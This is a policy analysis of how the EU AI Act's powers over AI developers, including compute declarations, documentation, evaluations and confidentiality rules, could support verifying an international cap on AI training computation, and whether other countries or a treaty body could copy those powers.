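On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging rival laboratories to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He asked them to accept outside evaluators inside their companies and to seek an antitrust exemption in Washington so that they could coordinate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

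Four days later Ursula von der Leyen used Amodei's phrase, "pace the frontier", in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She said the EU wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on "model evaluation, verification, early warning" (Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (2026)). Some members of Parliament doubted that Europe could do much, because most leading developers are based elsewhere (Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026)).

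The EU cannot slow the leading developers by itself, as sceptics say, but a slowdown that others agreed to would still need someone to check it. A company or country that slows down alone may lose its position to one that does not. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. In July, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to the technology company amodo. The EU has no such tools either, but it has legal powers over some of the same companies.

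### What verification needs

The most detailed account of the problem is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). It covers rules on work that keeps thousands of advanced chips busy for several months. The process starts with declarations, in which companies and other owners of large computing clusters report which clusters they have and what they use them for. A verifier then has to establish four things:

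- the declared work happened as the company described it;
- the declared work complies with the rules;
- known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- nobody has hidden a data centre, or spread a large number of chips over many small sites.

If all four are true, no large violation can have taken place. Baker and colleagues also point out that the arrangement is only about as good as its weakest check, because a careful cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. If three checks would each catch 90% of violations and the fourth only 10%, the cheat's risk of being caught is about 10%.

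They describe six ways of gathering the evidence. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but they work only if someone who knows about the violation talks or makes a mistake.

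Other governments must also be able to trust the evidence. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose purpose-built devices in data centres and a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where tests can run on secret models without revealing them. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Satellites and spies show in broad terms what another country is investing in chips and power, but they do not reliably show what the chips are computing, so the country under scrutiny has to cooperate.

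*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) distinguishes approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The EU's powers are closest to oversight, since an authority examines a company and vouches for what it finds. One of the paper's authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the AI Office's scientific panel.

### What the EU's powers supply

| Need | What EU law offers | What is missing |
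|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Notice of training above 10^25 operations; technical documentation; model reports from signatories of the code | Any duty to report all the chips a company owns or rents |
| Checking that a declaration is accurate | Requests for records, with fines for misleading answers | Entry to a model developer's premises; a power to interview its staff |
| Checking that a declared model follows the rules | Evaluations, with access up to the weights | Grounds other than those in the AI Act |
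| Finding undeclared work | Whistleblower reports, complaints and alerts from the scientific panel | Any power to search for it |
| Evidence that others can trust | Formal decisions open to review by a court; exchange with foreign regulators | Independence from the EU, which may itself be a party |

The EU's powers are strongest for obtaining declarations, because few other authorities can require a developer to state how much computation it used to train a model and fine it for lying.

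The EU's powers also fit what Baker and colleagues recommend when evidence is ambiguous. They suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, call for a temporary pause, or impose a partial penalty. The Commission can do something comparable at each step, by requesting more information, evaluating the model, requesting that the provider restrict it, and imposing a fine. Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, whereas the AI Act punishes a refusal without presuming that the company is hiding anything else.

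However, these powers all serve the AI Act. If states agreed on a limit that the Act does not contain, a company that exceeded it would not break EU law by doing so, and the Commission could not open a case about it. The Commission could use only evidence that it was already entitled to collect under the Act. The more the agreement overlapped with the Act, the more useful the powers would be.

The EU's powers and an international agreement would overlap well on computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, uses limits on pre-training computation as a stand-in for danger, because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. The *Summary* (2026) of that work by MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks, adds that measuring what the most advanced models can do is still difficult. An agreement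 that banned models with a particular dangerous ability would therefore be harder to check than one that limited computation, whoever did the checking.

### A cap on training computation

Suppose that the United States, China, the EU and others agree that nobody may use more than 10^27 operations in a single training run. That is a hundred times the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits of this general type, in a coalition led by the United States and China that would verify them by tracking AI chips. (The cap and all the figures in this example are invented.)

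Take a chip that can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and assume that training uses 40% of that on average. A cluster of 100,000 such chips performs:

100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations per second

It would reach the cap in 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

### A declared run

A company that sells its models in the EU tells the Commission that it will use 6.0 × 10^26 operations on this cluster. At the rate above, the run should take about 87 days.

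The Commission can compare that figure with two others. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in training. With 2 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^26

The other comparison is electricity use. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of other equipment, the cluster draws 140 megawatts and uses about 290 gigawatt-hours in 87 days.

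Every provider must keep technical documentation that includes the model's number of parameters, number of training data points, training time, computation and energy use, so a false figure has to be consistent with several others. If the company had really trained for 150 days, it would have used 1.04 × 10^27 operations, just over the cap, and about 500 gigawatt-hours. To hide that, it would have to change the training time and energy figures, and alter the number of parameters or data points to match. The Commission could then ask for the cluster's job logs and electricity bills, and fine the company if these records were false.

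The comparison is rough because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the share of a chip's maximum speed that training achieves varies widely. If the estimate could be wrong by a quarter, a declared figure of 6 × 10^26 would mean a true figure between 4.5 and 7.5 × 10^26, safely below the cap. With a declared figure of 9.5 × 10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.1 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27, and the documents alone could not show whether the company had complied.

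Re-running part of the training would give a firmer answer. If the company saves copies of the model during training, a verifier can start from one copy, repeat the next stretch with the same code and data, and check whether the result matches the next copy. Repeating a thousandth of this run would take 1,000 chips about nine days. The Commission could probably get the code and the saved copies in an evaluation, although the rules on access do not name training data. Baker and colleagues also consider it an unsolved problem to detect code and data that a company has designed to pass such a check.

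Access to the finished weights helps less than one might expect. They show how large the model is, not how much computation produced it.

The Act has one advantage over the agreement in this example, because it counts the cumulative computation used to train a model. Under the agreement, a company could train with 9 × 10^26 operations, stop, and start what it calls a new run from the resulting model with another 9 × 10^26. Each run would be below the cap, but the company's file in the EU should show 1.8 × 10^27. Negotiators could avoid the loophole by counting the same way.

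### An undeclared run

Now suppose the same company secretly trains another model with 1.5 × 10^27 operations. A verifier could detect this by accounting for the use of every chip. If the company has 300,000 chips, it can perform about 7.6 × 10^27 operations in a year. If it reports using 2 × 10^27 to train the models it sells and 3 × 10^27 to run them for customers, 2.6 × 10^27 operations remain unexplained, enough for two training runs at the cap.

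The Commission lacks the first number in this calculation because the Act requires providers to report how much computation went into a model, not how many chips they have. The Commission could ask for the total only if it needed it to assess compliance with the Act. It might argue that it did, because a provider must notify it of any model that crosses 10^25 operations, and asking about other large runs is a way to check whether the provider has done so. The company could reply that the Act does not cover a model it keeps for research, and the dispute over unreleased models shows how well that reply might work.

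Even so, the question has some value. If the company answers falsely about a model it should have notified, the Commission can fine it for the false answer as well as for the missing notice. A company with something to hide would do better to refuse on legal grounds, but refusing would give the Commission a reason to investigate it.

The Commission would most likely learn of the run because someone reported it. The run would occupy 100,000 chips for about seven months, and engineers, managers and data centre staff would all notice. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and well tried, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The Commission already has an anonymous reporting tool, but it is for breaches of the AI Act, so a report about a run that broke only the international cap would fall outside its purpose.

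### A model never offered in the EU

If a company never places a model on the EU market, it owes the Commission no notice, documentation or answers about it. The Act does cover foreign providers of AI *systems* if people in the EU use the system's output, according to the text Osborne Clarke reproduces. That rule might cover a New York consultancy that used the model to write reports for clients in Paris, but it would apply to the system, not to the training run behind the model.

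Splitting a business into several companies is less of an obstacle. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes firms that separate development from sales to obscure who the provider is, and argues that the Act limits this tactic because it assigns roles by actual control. This rule helps when one company in a group trains a model and another sells it in the EU, but not when nobody sells it there.

The Commission may still learn about a hidden model through one that the company sells. Developers often use a large model to produce training data for a smaller one. If the smaller model reaches the EU market, its documentation must describe the type and origin of that data, and the Commission can ask which model generated it. If the answer is an internal model trained with 3 × 10^27 operations, the Commission would have found a violation of the cap, even though it has no power over the internal model itself.

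Testing public products would not reveal this because, as Baker and colleagues note, such tests miss models that nobody outside the company uses.

### Training in a data centre abroad

If a company trains its model in Texas or Inner Mongolia and sells it in the EU, the Commission can ask for the same logs, bills and saved copies as for a model trained in France. But it cannot inspect the training data centre. It has no right to enter premises in a case about a model, and the rules on technical access mention only the infrastructure that *hosts* a model, which may be far from where it was trained.

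Article 91 lets the Commission question the provider of a model about its own compliance, so a cloud company that owns the data centre and only rented out the chips has no duty to answer. Some cloud companies also develop models, but a request to them as model providers would cover their own models, not their customers'. The country where the data centre stands could also forbid the company to hand over its records.

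Foreign governments are in a better position here. Baker and colleagues suggest that, under an agreement, cloud companies and host governments could be expected to detect and report violations on their own computers or territory, so that a failure to report would be a sign of complicity. The EU could accept that duty for data centres on its own territory, but it would have to depend on others accepting it for most of the world's training.

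### Passing the evidence on

The Commission can help check an international agreement only if it can share what it learns, and EU law makes secrecy the default. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave office. The implementing regulation on evaluations extends that rule to the outside experts who test models. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. According to Recital 167, the purpose of Article 78 is to make cooperation between authorities "trustful and constructive".

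Companies can use these rules to resist disclosure. Oxford Law Blogs lists trade-secrecy claims among the obstacles to enforcement. A claim that delays the Commission for a month in its own case could delay a foreign government for much longer, because that government has no power to settle the claim.

Besides limiting disclosure, Article 78 limits what data authorities can collect and keep. Its second paragraph, in the version on Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, lets them request only data that they strictly need and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. A treaty verifier would want to keep records for years, for example to compare a company's 2027 declaration with what comes to light in 2030. The Commission could probably keep files for as long as it might still impose a fine, but keeping them solely to check a treaty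 would be hard to justify.

The regulation on evaluations also bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets that it obtains for its proceedings "unless otherwise provided for" in the Act. The Act does provide otherwise, in the fifth paragraph of Article 78. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, it allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU, on four conditions:

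- the exchange is necessary;
- it accords with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements;
- the recipient is a regulatory authority of a third country;
- an arrangement with that country guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

The text does not state what the exchange must be necessary for. An exchange is easiest to justify when a foreign regulator is investigating the same company for the same failure, because both authorities would be enforcing similar rules. Sending a company's training records abroad so that a rival power can check a cap on computation would be harder to justify, and the company would surely argue that it was not necessary for applying the AI Act. The Commission would have a much better answer if the EU had joined the agreement and the agreement required such exchanges.

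The condition that the recipient be another country's regulatory authority could matter more in practice. The UK AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced testers of advanced models, but it is a research body with no power to regulate companies. The Commission might have to make its arrangement with a British regulator instead, or persuade a court to read "regulatory authority" broadly. An international secretariat would not qualify, because it is not an authority of any country.

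China presents a similar difficulty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies with an interest in the subject and concludes that Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate risks from the most advanced AI. It argues that cooperation needs institutions on both sides that can evaluate capabilities and speak with authority. The Commission could not assume that commitments made by one of these Chinese bodies would bind the others.

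Article 78's fourth paragraph preserves the authorities' rights to exchange information and spread warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". This seems to mean cooperation within the EU, because the next paragraph sets conditions for exchanges with countries outside it. Those conditions would have little point if the fourth paragraph already let the authorities warn any government.

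The Commission could avoid much of this by sending a conclusion instead of the documents. A statement that the records support the declared figure, and that the figure is below the cap, reveals no source code, weights or training method. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that technical checks report only a pass or a fail, so that they can leak very little. Professional secrecy might still cover the conclusion, since it concerns a named company.

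The company could also consent to disclosure by sending other governments the same file it gave the Commission. A developer that has stayed below the cap may well want them to know. The copy would be more credible than a press release because the company risked a fine if the original was misleading. This needs no arrangement between governments, but it works only for companies with nothing to hide.

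Politics may be a bigger obstacle than law. The United States can question its own companies and would mostly want evidence about Chinese ones. The Commission is likely to know less about these, since the leading Chinese developers have not signed the Code of Practice. China would want evidence about American companies, which the Commission has. The evidence most useful to the agreement would therefore be confidential records about American companies, which the Commission would have to send to China. The United States is very unlikely to accept that unless it receives something comparable.

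### Military and intelligence work

The Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes applies only to AI systems that serve those purposes exclusively. If a company sells a model to both an army and ordinary customers, the Act therefore still applies to the model's civilian use.

The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, so a lawyer could argue that a model sold only to a European defence ministry is still covered by the rules for general-purpose models. The argument would probably fail, because the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security and no government would readily let the Commission examine its defence projects on the basis of that omission.

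Rival states are likely to worry most about these uses. Harack and colleagues design their proposals on the assumption that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover it. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of effort.

The exclusion also weakens checks on civilian companies. If a company with 2.6 × 10^27 unexplained operations said its chips had been doing secret work for its government, the Commission could not test the claim. The agreement would need its own rule for this, perhaps a separate allowance for secret computation that inspectors could measure without learning its purpose.

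### Is partial evidence worth having?

A state that means to cheat can avoid the Commission's view by training a model in a hidden data centre, keeping it out of the EU and using it only for its army. By Baker and colleagues' reasoning about the weakest part, better checks on declared models would then add almost nothing, because a state that saw the agreement as a serious threat would not cheat with a declared model.

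This is true of some cheats but not others. Suppose the EU's checks raise the chance of catching a false declaration about a model on its market from 10% to 80%, while the chance of finding a hidden run stays at 10%. A government training a secret model for its army faces the same risk as before. A company that wants to exceed the cap and then sell the result in the EU faces a risk eight times as high. It could avoid the increase by keeping the model off the EU market, but it would lose customers who were a large part of the reason for training it. Baker and colleagues allow for this by assuming in their rule that no route is much more expensive than another.

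Many of the companies able to train at this scale want customers. The Commission's powers could make an honest declaration their best option, if it uses those powers often enough for companies to notice. The Commission's safety unit has about 40 people, too few to check every large training run in depth.

When the Commission checks a company's declarations, other governments also have less computing to account for. In the example above, the company's chips could perform 7.6 × 10^27 operations in a year, which foreign intelligence agencies might estimate from satellite images and power supplies. If the Commission can confirm that 2 × 10^27 went into training the models that the company sells, other governments only have to ask about the remaining 5.6 × 10^27. This combines evidence that neither the Commission nor the other governments could have gathered alone. Harack and colleagues likewise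 recommend combining tools that make up for one another's weaknesses.

Some agreements could be verified without complete information. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip part of the work if it only wants to confirm a narrower claim, such as how a company used a particular cluster. A promise to test every released model for its ability to help build biological weapons is narrower still, and the Commission could check it for models on the EU market without knowing about hidden data centres.

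Other governments might overestimate what the evidence shows. If the Commission reported that a company "complies with the cap" after checking only the models it sells in the EU, officials in Washington or Beijing might conclude that there was nothing left to find. The Commission would have to state which models it had checked, what period the checks covered, whose records it had used, and that it had not looked for other models.

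## Could other countries or a treaty body copy the EU's powers?

The Commission has no clear right to ask about a model that a company trains in Texas and never offers in Europe, but an American regulator with similar powers could ask. For checking compliance with an international agreement, the EU's rules may therefore be more useful as a template for other governments than as a source of evidence. Each government could give similar powers to its own regulator and let outsiders check how the regulator works, or governments could jointly give powers to a body created by treaty.

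### What is easy to copy

Another legislature could copy the AI Act's computation threshold in one line, but it would also need the counting rules. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations for a model's main training run and another 3 × 10^24 to refine it, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the 10^25 threshold, so the EU presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A country that counted only the main run would leave the model out. Countries' rules would also diverge if they copied the figure but not the EU's later updates to it.

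Other countries could copy the standard documentation requirements just as easily, and these become more useful as more countries adopt them. A developer could write one file for all the regulators. If it wanted to understate its training computation, it would have to give them all the same false figures, and any of them might notice that the figures were false.

Another country could also copy the July 2026 list of access types into its own law almost unchanged. The list ranges from API access to the model's weights and everything an employee can see. Using that access is harder, because it takes specialists to design and run the tests, and many governments would struggle to hire even as many as the Commission has.

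Countries could share a list of vetted evaluators, which would help because there are so few. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a page from the advocacy group Fathom, sets out an American proposal for governments to set safety goals and authorise independent verification organisations, from which companies could voluntarily seek certification. Because companies would decide whether to take part, these organisations would be more like the evaluators that companies hire under the Code of Practice than the experts the Commission appoints.

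Any country can pass a law that fines companies for refusing requests, but the fine works only if a company would rather comply than leave the market. For example, a hypothetical company might have a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU and €100 million from a small country. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €600 million, which is about 55 days of the company's EU sales but six years of its sales in the small country, so it would probably leave the small country. If the small country based the fine on local sales instead, the maximum would be €3 million, and the company could ignore it.

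### What depends on the EU's position

The EU can threaten large fines because providers don't want to lose its market. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), published by a technology policy think tank in Washington.

The EU's legal system is also unusual. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI rules, points out that an EU regulation is the only instrument of international law that automatically binds private companies as well as governments. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, which must then pass their own laws. In the EU, a company can challenge the Commission in a court whose rulings all 27 member states must accept. The Commission can also investigate Mistral without the French government's permission, whereas a national regulator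 might come under pressure to protect a leading local company.

The United States and China do not need most of this, because each has a large market and its own courts. They also have most of the developers. Nagrath cites an estimate that 12 developers have probably trained a model above 10^25 operations, seven of them American and one European. A home government could let its officials enter a laboratory and question staff, which the Commission cannot do when it investigates a model. Copies of the EU's powers would therefore be most useful in the United States and China.

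A country that copied the AI Act word for word would also copy its gaps. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the dispute over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents shows that this is uncertain. Another legislature could avoid the dispute by stating whether its law covers unreleased models.

The military exclusion is a bigger problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions in many of the places it studied. It adds that governments often do not publish their defence rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether secret rules exist.

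### National regulators that outsiders check

The best-developed plan for the first approach is by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. One of its co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the AI Office's scientific panel. It would work in four steps:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for advanced civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into law, and its own regulator enforces them against its companies.
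3. A new International AI Organization checks the state's laws and regulator, and certifies the state, not its companies.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise aviation safety and leaves them to inspect airlines. The plan also borrows from the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering.

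Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a state to write the import ban into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments usually find it hard to act together to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but under this rule the ban would take effect unless they acted together to prevent it.

The EU would probably pass an audit of its laws more easily than an audit of how it applies them, because the Commission has not announced an evaluation of any model. An auditor might pick three models at random and ask how the Commission had checked the computation figure for each. If officials had only read the companies' forms, other governments would learn little from the audit certificate.

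The plan's main attraction is that confidential records about American companies would stay with an American regulator, and China would receive only a judgement about that regulator. States that could not afford their own regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them.

In return, each government would have to rely on an audit of its rival's regulator. An audit can reveal that a regulator has no staff or never asks questions, but it is much less likely to catch one that helps a national champion hide a training run, because the company and the regulator could keep matching false records. Harack and Trager's 2025 work on verification uses devices in data centres and a site that both sides inspect, so it depends less on trusting a rival's officials. It also covers military AI, which the 2023 plan left out in the expectation that progress there would be slower.

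Another difficulty is that certified states could credibly threaten a small country with the import ban, but hardly the United States. In Germany, more than 76% of companies that use AI rely on American models, according to Nagrath. If the United States refused to join and the EU enforced the ban, most of those companies would lose their main AI tools. China would be easier to exclude from Europe's AI market, where its chatbots have 0.03% of the traffic, but it would also lose less by being excluded.

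Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group of states if a broad agreement takes too long. A group without the United States and China would directly supervise few of the leading developers, but its members could still set common conditions for selling models in their combined market. A developer would find several large markets harder to give up than one.

National regulators could also develop tools that a later treaty would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that many methods for checking treaties would also be useful for domestic regulation, but that most need years of research first. A regulator that learned to check a company's chip records under its own law could offer a tested method when treaty negotiations began.

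*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate the running of trained models, identifies things that only a group of states can create, including shared certification authorities and mutual recognition of cryptographic attestations, which are digital proofs that a chip or program did what its owner says. The study leaves routine enforcement to national authorities and companies, which is consistent with the 2023 plan.

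### What the United States and China would have to do

To copy the EU's powers, the United States would need a federal regulator with compulsory powers over developers of advanced models. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic instead signed a legally non-binding White House pledge to keep their AI in check, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

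Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced a bill that comes closer to what certification would require. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could cost a company about $91 million, well below the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion unless the board found many violations at once.

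The laws in California, New York and Illinois already go further than the pledge, because they require companies to publish safety information, report incidents and, in Illinois, undergo outside audits. But the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so California could not join a certification scheme on its own. The federal government could perhaps present the state laws as part of its national system, though developers in states without such laws would still not be covered.

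China would have to name one regulator with authority over all its leading developers. Asia Society found that it has no such regulator. China would also have to let foreign auditors examine that regulator's files. This is a smaller concession than letting foreigners into the companies, but the auditors would need to see some real cases to judge more than the written rules.

### A treaty body with its own powers

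A treaty body could question companies directly and test their models itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual precedent because it sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews similar treaty proposals and recommends a conditional safety treaty.

The advantage over certification is that the same inspectors would examine American and Chinese companies by the same methods, so neither government would have to trust the other's regulator. The drawback is that the inspectors would learn secrets from both sides. Trager and colleagues prefer to leave companies to their own countries' regulators, partly because they think states might use a monitoring organisation to obtain the leading laboratories' technology.

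The EU's rules suggest some ways to reduce the risk. The EU limits how many members of its scientific panel can come from any one country, and a treaty body could go further by choosing most of its evaluators from countries without leading developers. It could also require evaluators to work on the developer's premises, where they could run tests without taking a copy of the weights. This would protect the weights better than the developer's ideas, because evaluators would still know any training methods they had read about.

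Enforcement would be harder to copy. The Commission can fine a company because the member states gave it that power and set up a court to review its decisions. The IAEA can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty. A treaty body for AI with the same arrangement could expose a breach by either country but not punish it.

Governments could give a treaty body powers like the EU's in stages. They might first let it receive declarations, then let it ask questions, and then let it commission tests. None of these powers needs an international court if the body reports refusals to the member states, which then decide how to respond, for example by stopping chip sales to the company. The power to fine could come last, or stay with national courts.

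| | Certified national regulators | Treaty body with its own powers |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company? | Its own country's regulator | International officials |
| What the United States must accept | A federal regulator with compulsory powers, and outside audits of it | International officials testing American models |
| What China must accept | One regulator with clear authority, and outside audits of it | International officials testing Chinese models |
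| Who sees company secrets? | The home regulator and, in sample cases, its auditors | The treaty body's staff and evaluators |
| Main weakness | A regulator may protect its own companies | Powerful states may refuse access or block penalties |

According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised on 24 November, the EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Virkkunen said Brussels was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Von der Leyen thought working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time.

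Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and civil society groups wrote to EU leaders in November asking them to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot give orders to banks. If Canada has something similar in mind, the board would help national regulators work together but would not have powers like the Commission's.

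### The network of evaluation bodies

The closest thing to a common institution is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

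The network compares testing methods and has no power over companies. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it presented its first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), on the automated evaluation of language models. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, the guidance explains how to choose tests that suit their purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's full ability, and keep logs.

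Either approach to international checking would need shared evaluation methods. In the hypothetical evaluation described earlier, the same model's score depended on its safeguards and on whether the experts trained it first. Two honest regulators using different methods could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a government that disliked one result could cite the other.

Regulators would also have to decide which results to share. According to AISI, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, except for sensitive material such as test questions about biological weapons and techniques for getting past safeguards. The Commission could follow the same rule when informing foreign governments, though EU confidentiality law would limit what it could say about a named company.

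American support for the network has limits. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said in February that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, as well as for sound measurement. Other members presumably defend their interests too. The network is therefore better suited to agreeing on how to score a test than to deciding whether an American company has passed it.

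Christoph wrote in May that the network was also developing shared approaches to documentation, and that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's work if it produced "useful, portable compliance information". The July guidance is about testing, so companies still have no common form to send to several governments.

Formal recognition of one another's findings would require more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on cross-border cooperation by asking, among other things:

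- whether the national accreditation body has joined an international mutual recognition arrangement;
- whether the country has signed a cooperation arrangement on AI with another country;
- whether it has taken part in joint investigations, enforcement assistance or information cooperation on AI since 2024;
- whether its compliance reviews or market-access arrangements cover AI services from abroad.

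The accreditation test is weak evidence about AI, because accreditation bodies deal with everything from medical laboratories to factory certificates. Joint investigations would be much better evidence. Regulators had an obvious opportunity for one after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, since the breaches crossed borders.

### American opposition and weak reciprocity

American objections to EU technology rules are already affecting trade policy. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows the US government to retaliate against foreign practices that burden American commerce. Two days later the Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act, which led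 President Trump to threaten tariffs. He also accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

A trade consultant quoted in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai expected US tariffs to hit European exporters with no connection to technology (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). Smaller countries that copied the EU's powers would face the same threat with less economic weight to resist it.

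These disputes concern other EU laws, but Nagrath makes a similar argument about the AI Act, objecting in particular to fines based on worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, while its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. The maximum fine for a breach involving a model is 3% of turnover, which for Microsoft would be about $8.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of its AI revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a fine near this figure is unlikely, but companies have to plan for the possibility.

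Nagrath also argues that Chinese companies escape a comparable burden because they sell so little in Europe. The same rules apply to American and Chinese companies, and a company that sells more there has more to gain from complying. But in practice the EU mostly examines American companies, which weakens its claim to be a neutral verifier. Europe also has few leading developers of its own for others to examine.

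EUalive's opinion article *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights* sees an advantage in this position, arguing that Europe's leverage comes from enforcing rights, not from the size of its AI industry. American officials are unlikely to be persuaded, because they would be giving access to their most valuable companies in return for access to perhaps one comparable European developer.

National regulation would remove much of the objection, since an American regulator would examine American companies. The EU could then reciprocate by relying on that regulator's tests. The AI Act has no procedure for recognising foreign model evaluations, but a company could answer a request for information with a thorough American test report, and the Commission might then see no need for its own test.

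The US government does not oppose all government control over AI models. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that in June the White House was pushing for limits on the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a proposed vetting system that made some in the industry wish for the previous administration's style of regulation. By September the White House was relying on a voluntary pledge. Other governments would want a US commitment that could survive such changes, which would probably require an act of Congress.

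Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration wanted to turn Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. EU countries worried about the pact's vague definitions, its wording on superintelligence and its effect on their freedom to regulate. A country that wanted both American chips and EU-style powers might have to consider whether the pact would limit those powers.

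### Compliance on paper

A government could copy the AI Act, appoint a regulator and never enforce the law. *AI Certification* (Cihon et al., 2021) identifies two common ways certification fails. The certified body may not do what its certificate implies, or it may do so without achieving the scheme's purpose. Christoph sees a similar risk in the EU, where companies might produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains no useful safety information.

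For example, an auditor who only counted training-data summaries would have recorded a great improvement during 2026, even though most large developers' summaries got poor grades for usefulness.

Cihon and colleagues recommend updating technical criteria and basing certification on things that stay valuable as technology changes, such as ethics training for developers. That makes sense for certifying a company's management, but a treaty would need stronger evidence, because a state could arrange ethics training without restraining anyone. Auditors could ask how many models a regulator had tested, how often it had found a company's figures wrong, and what it did next. They could also give the regulator's staff a file with a deliberate error and see whether they noticed.

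### Withholding models from Europe

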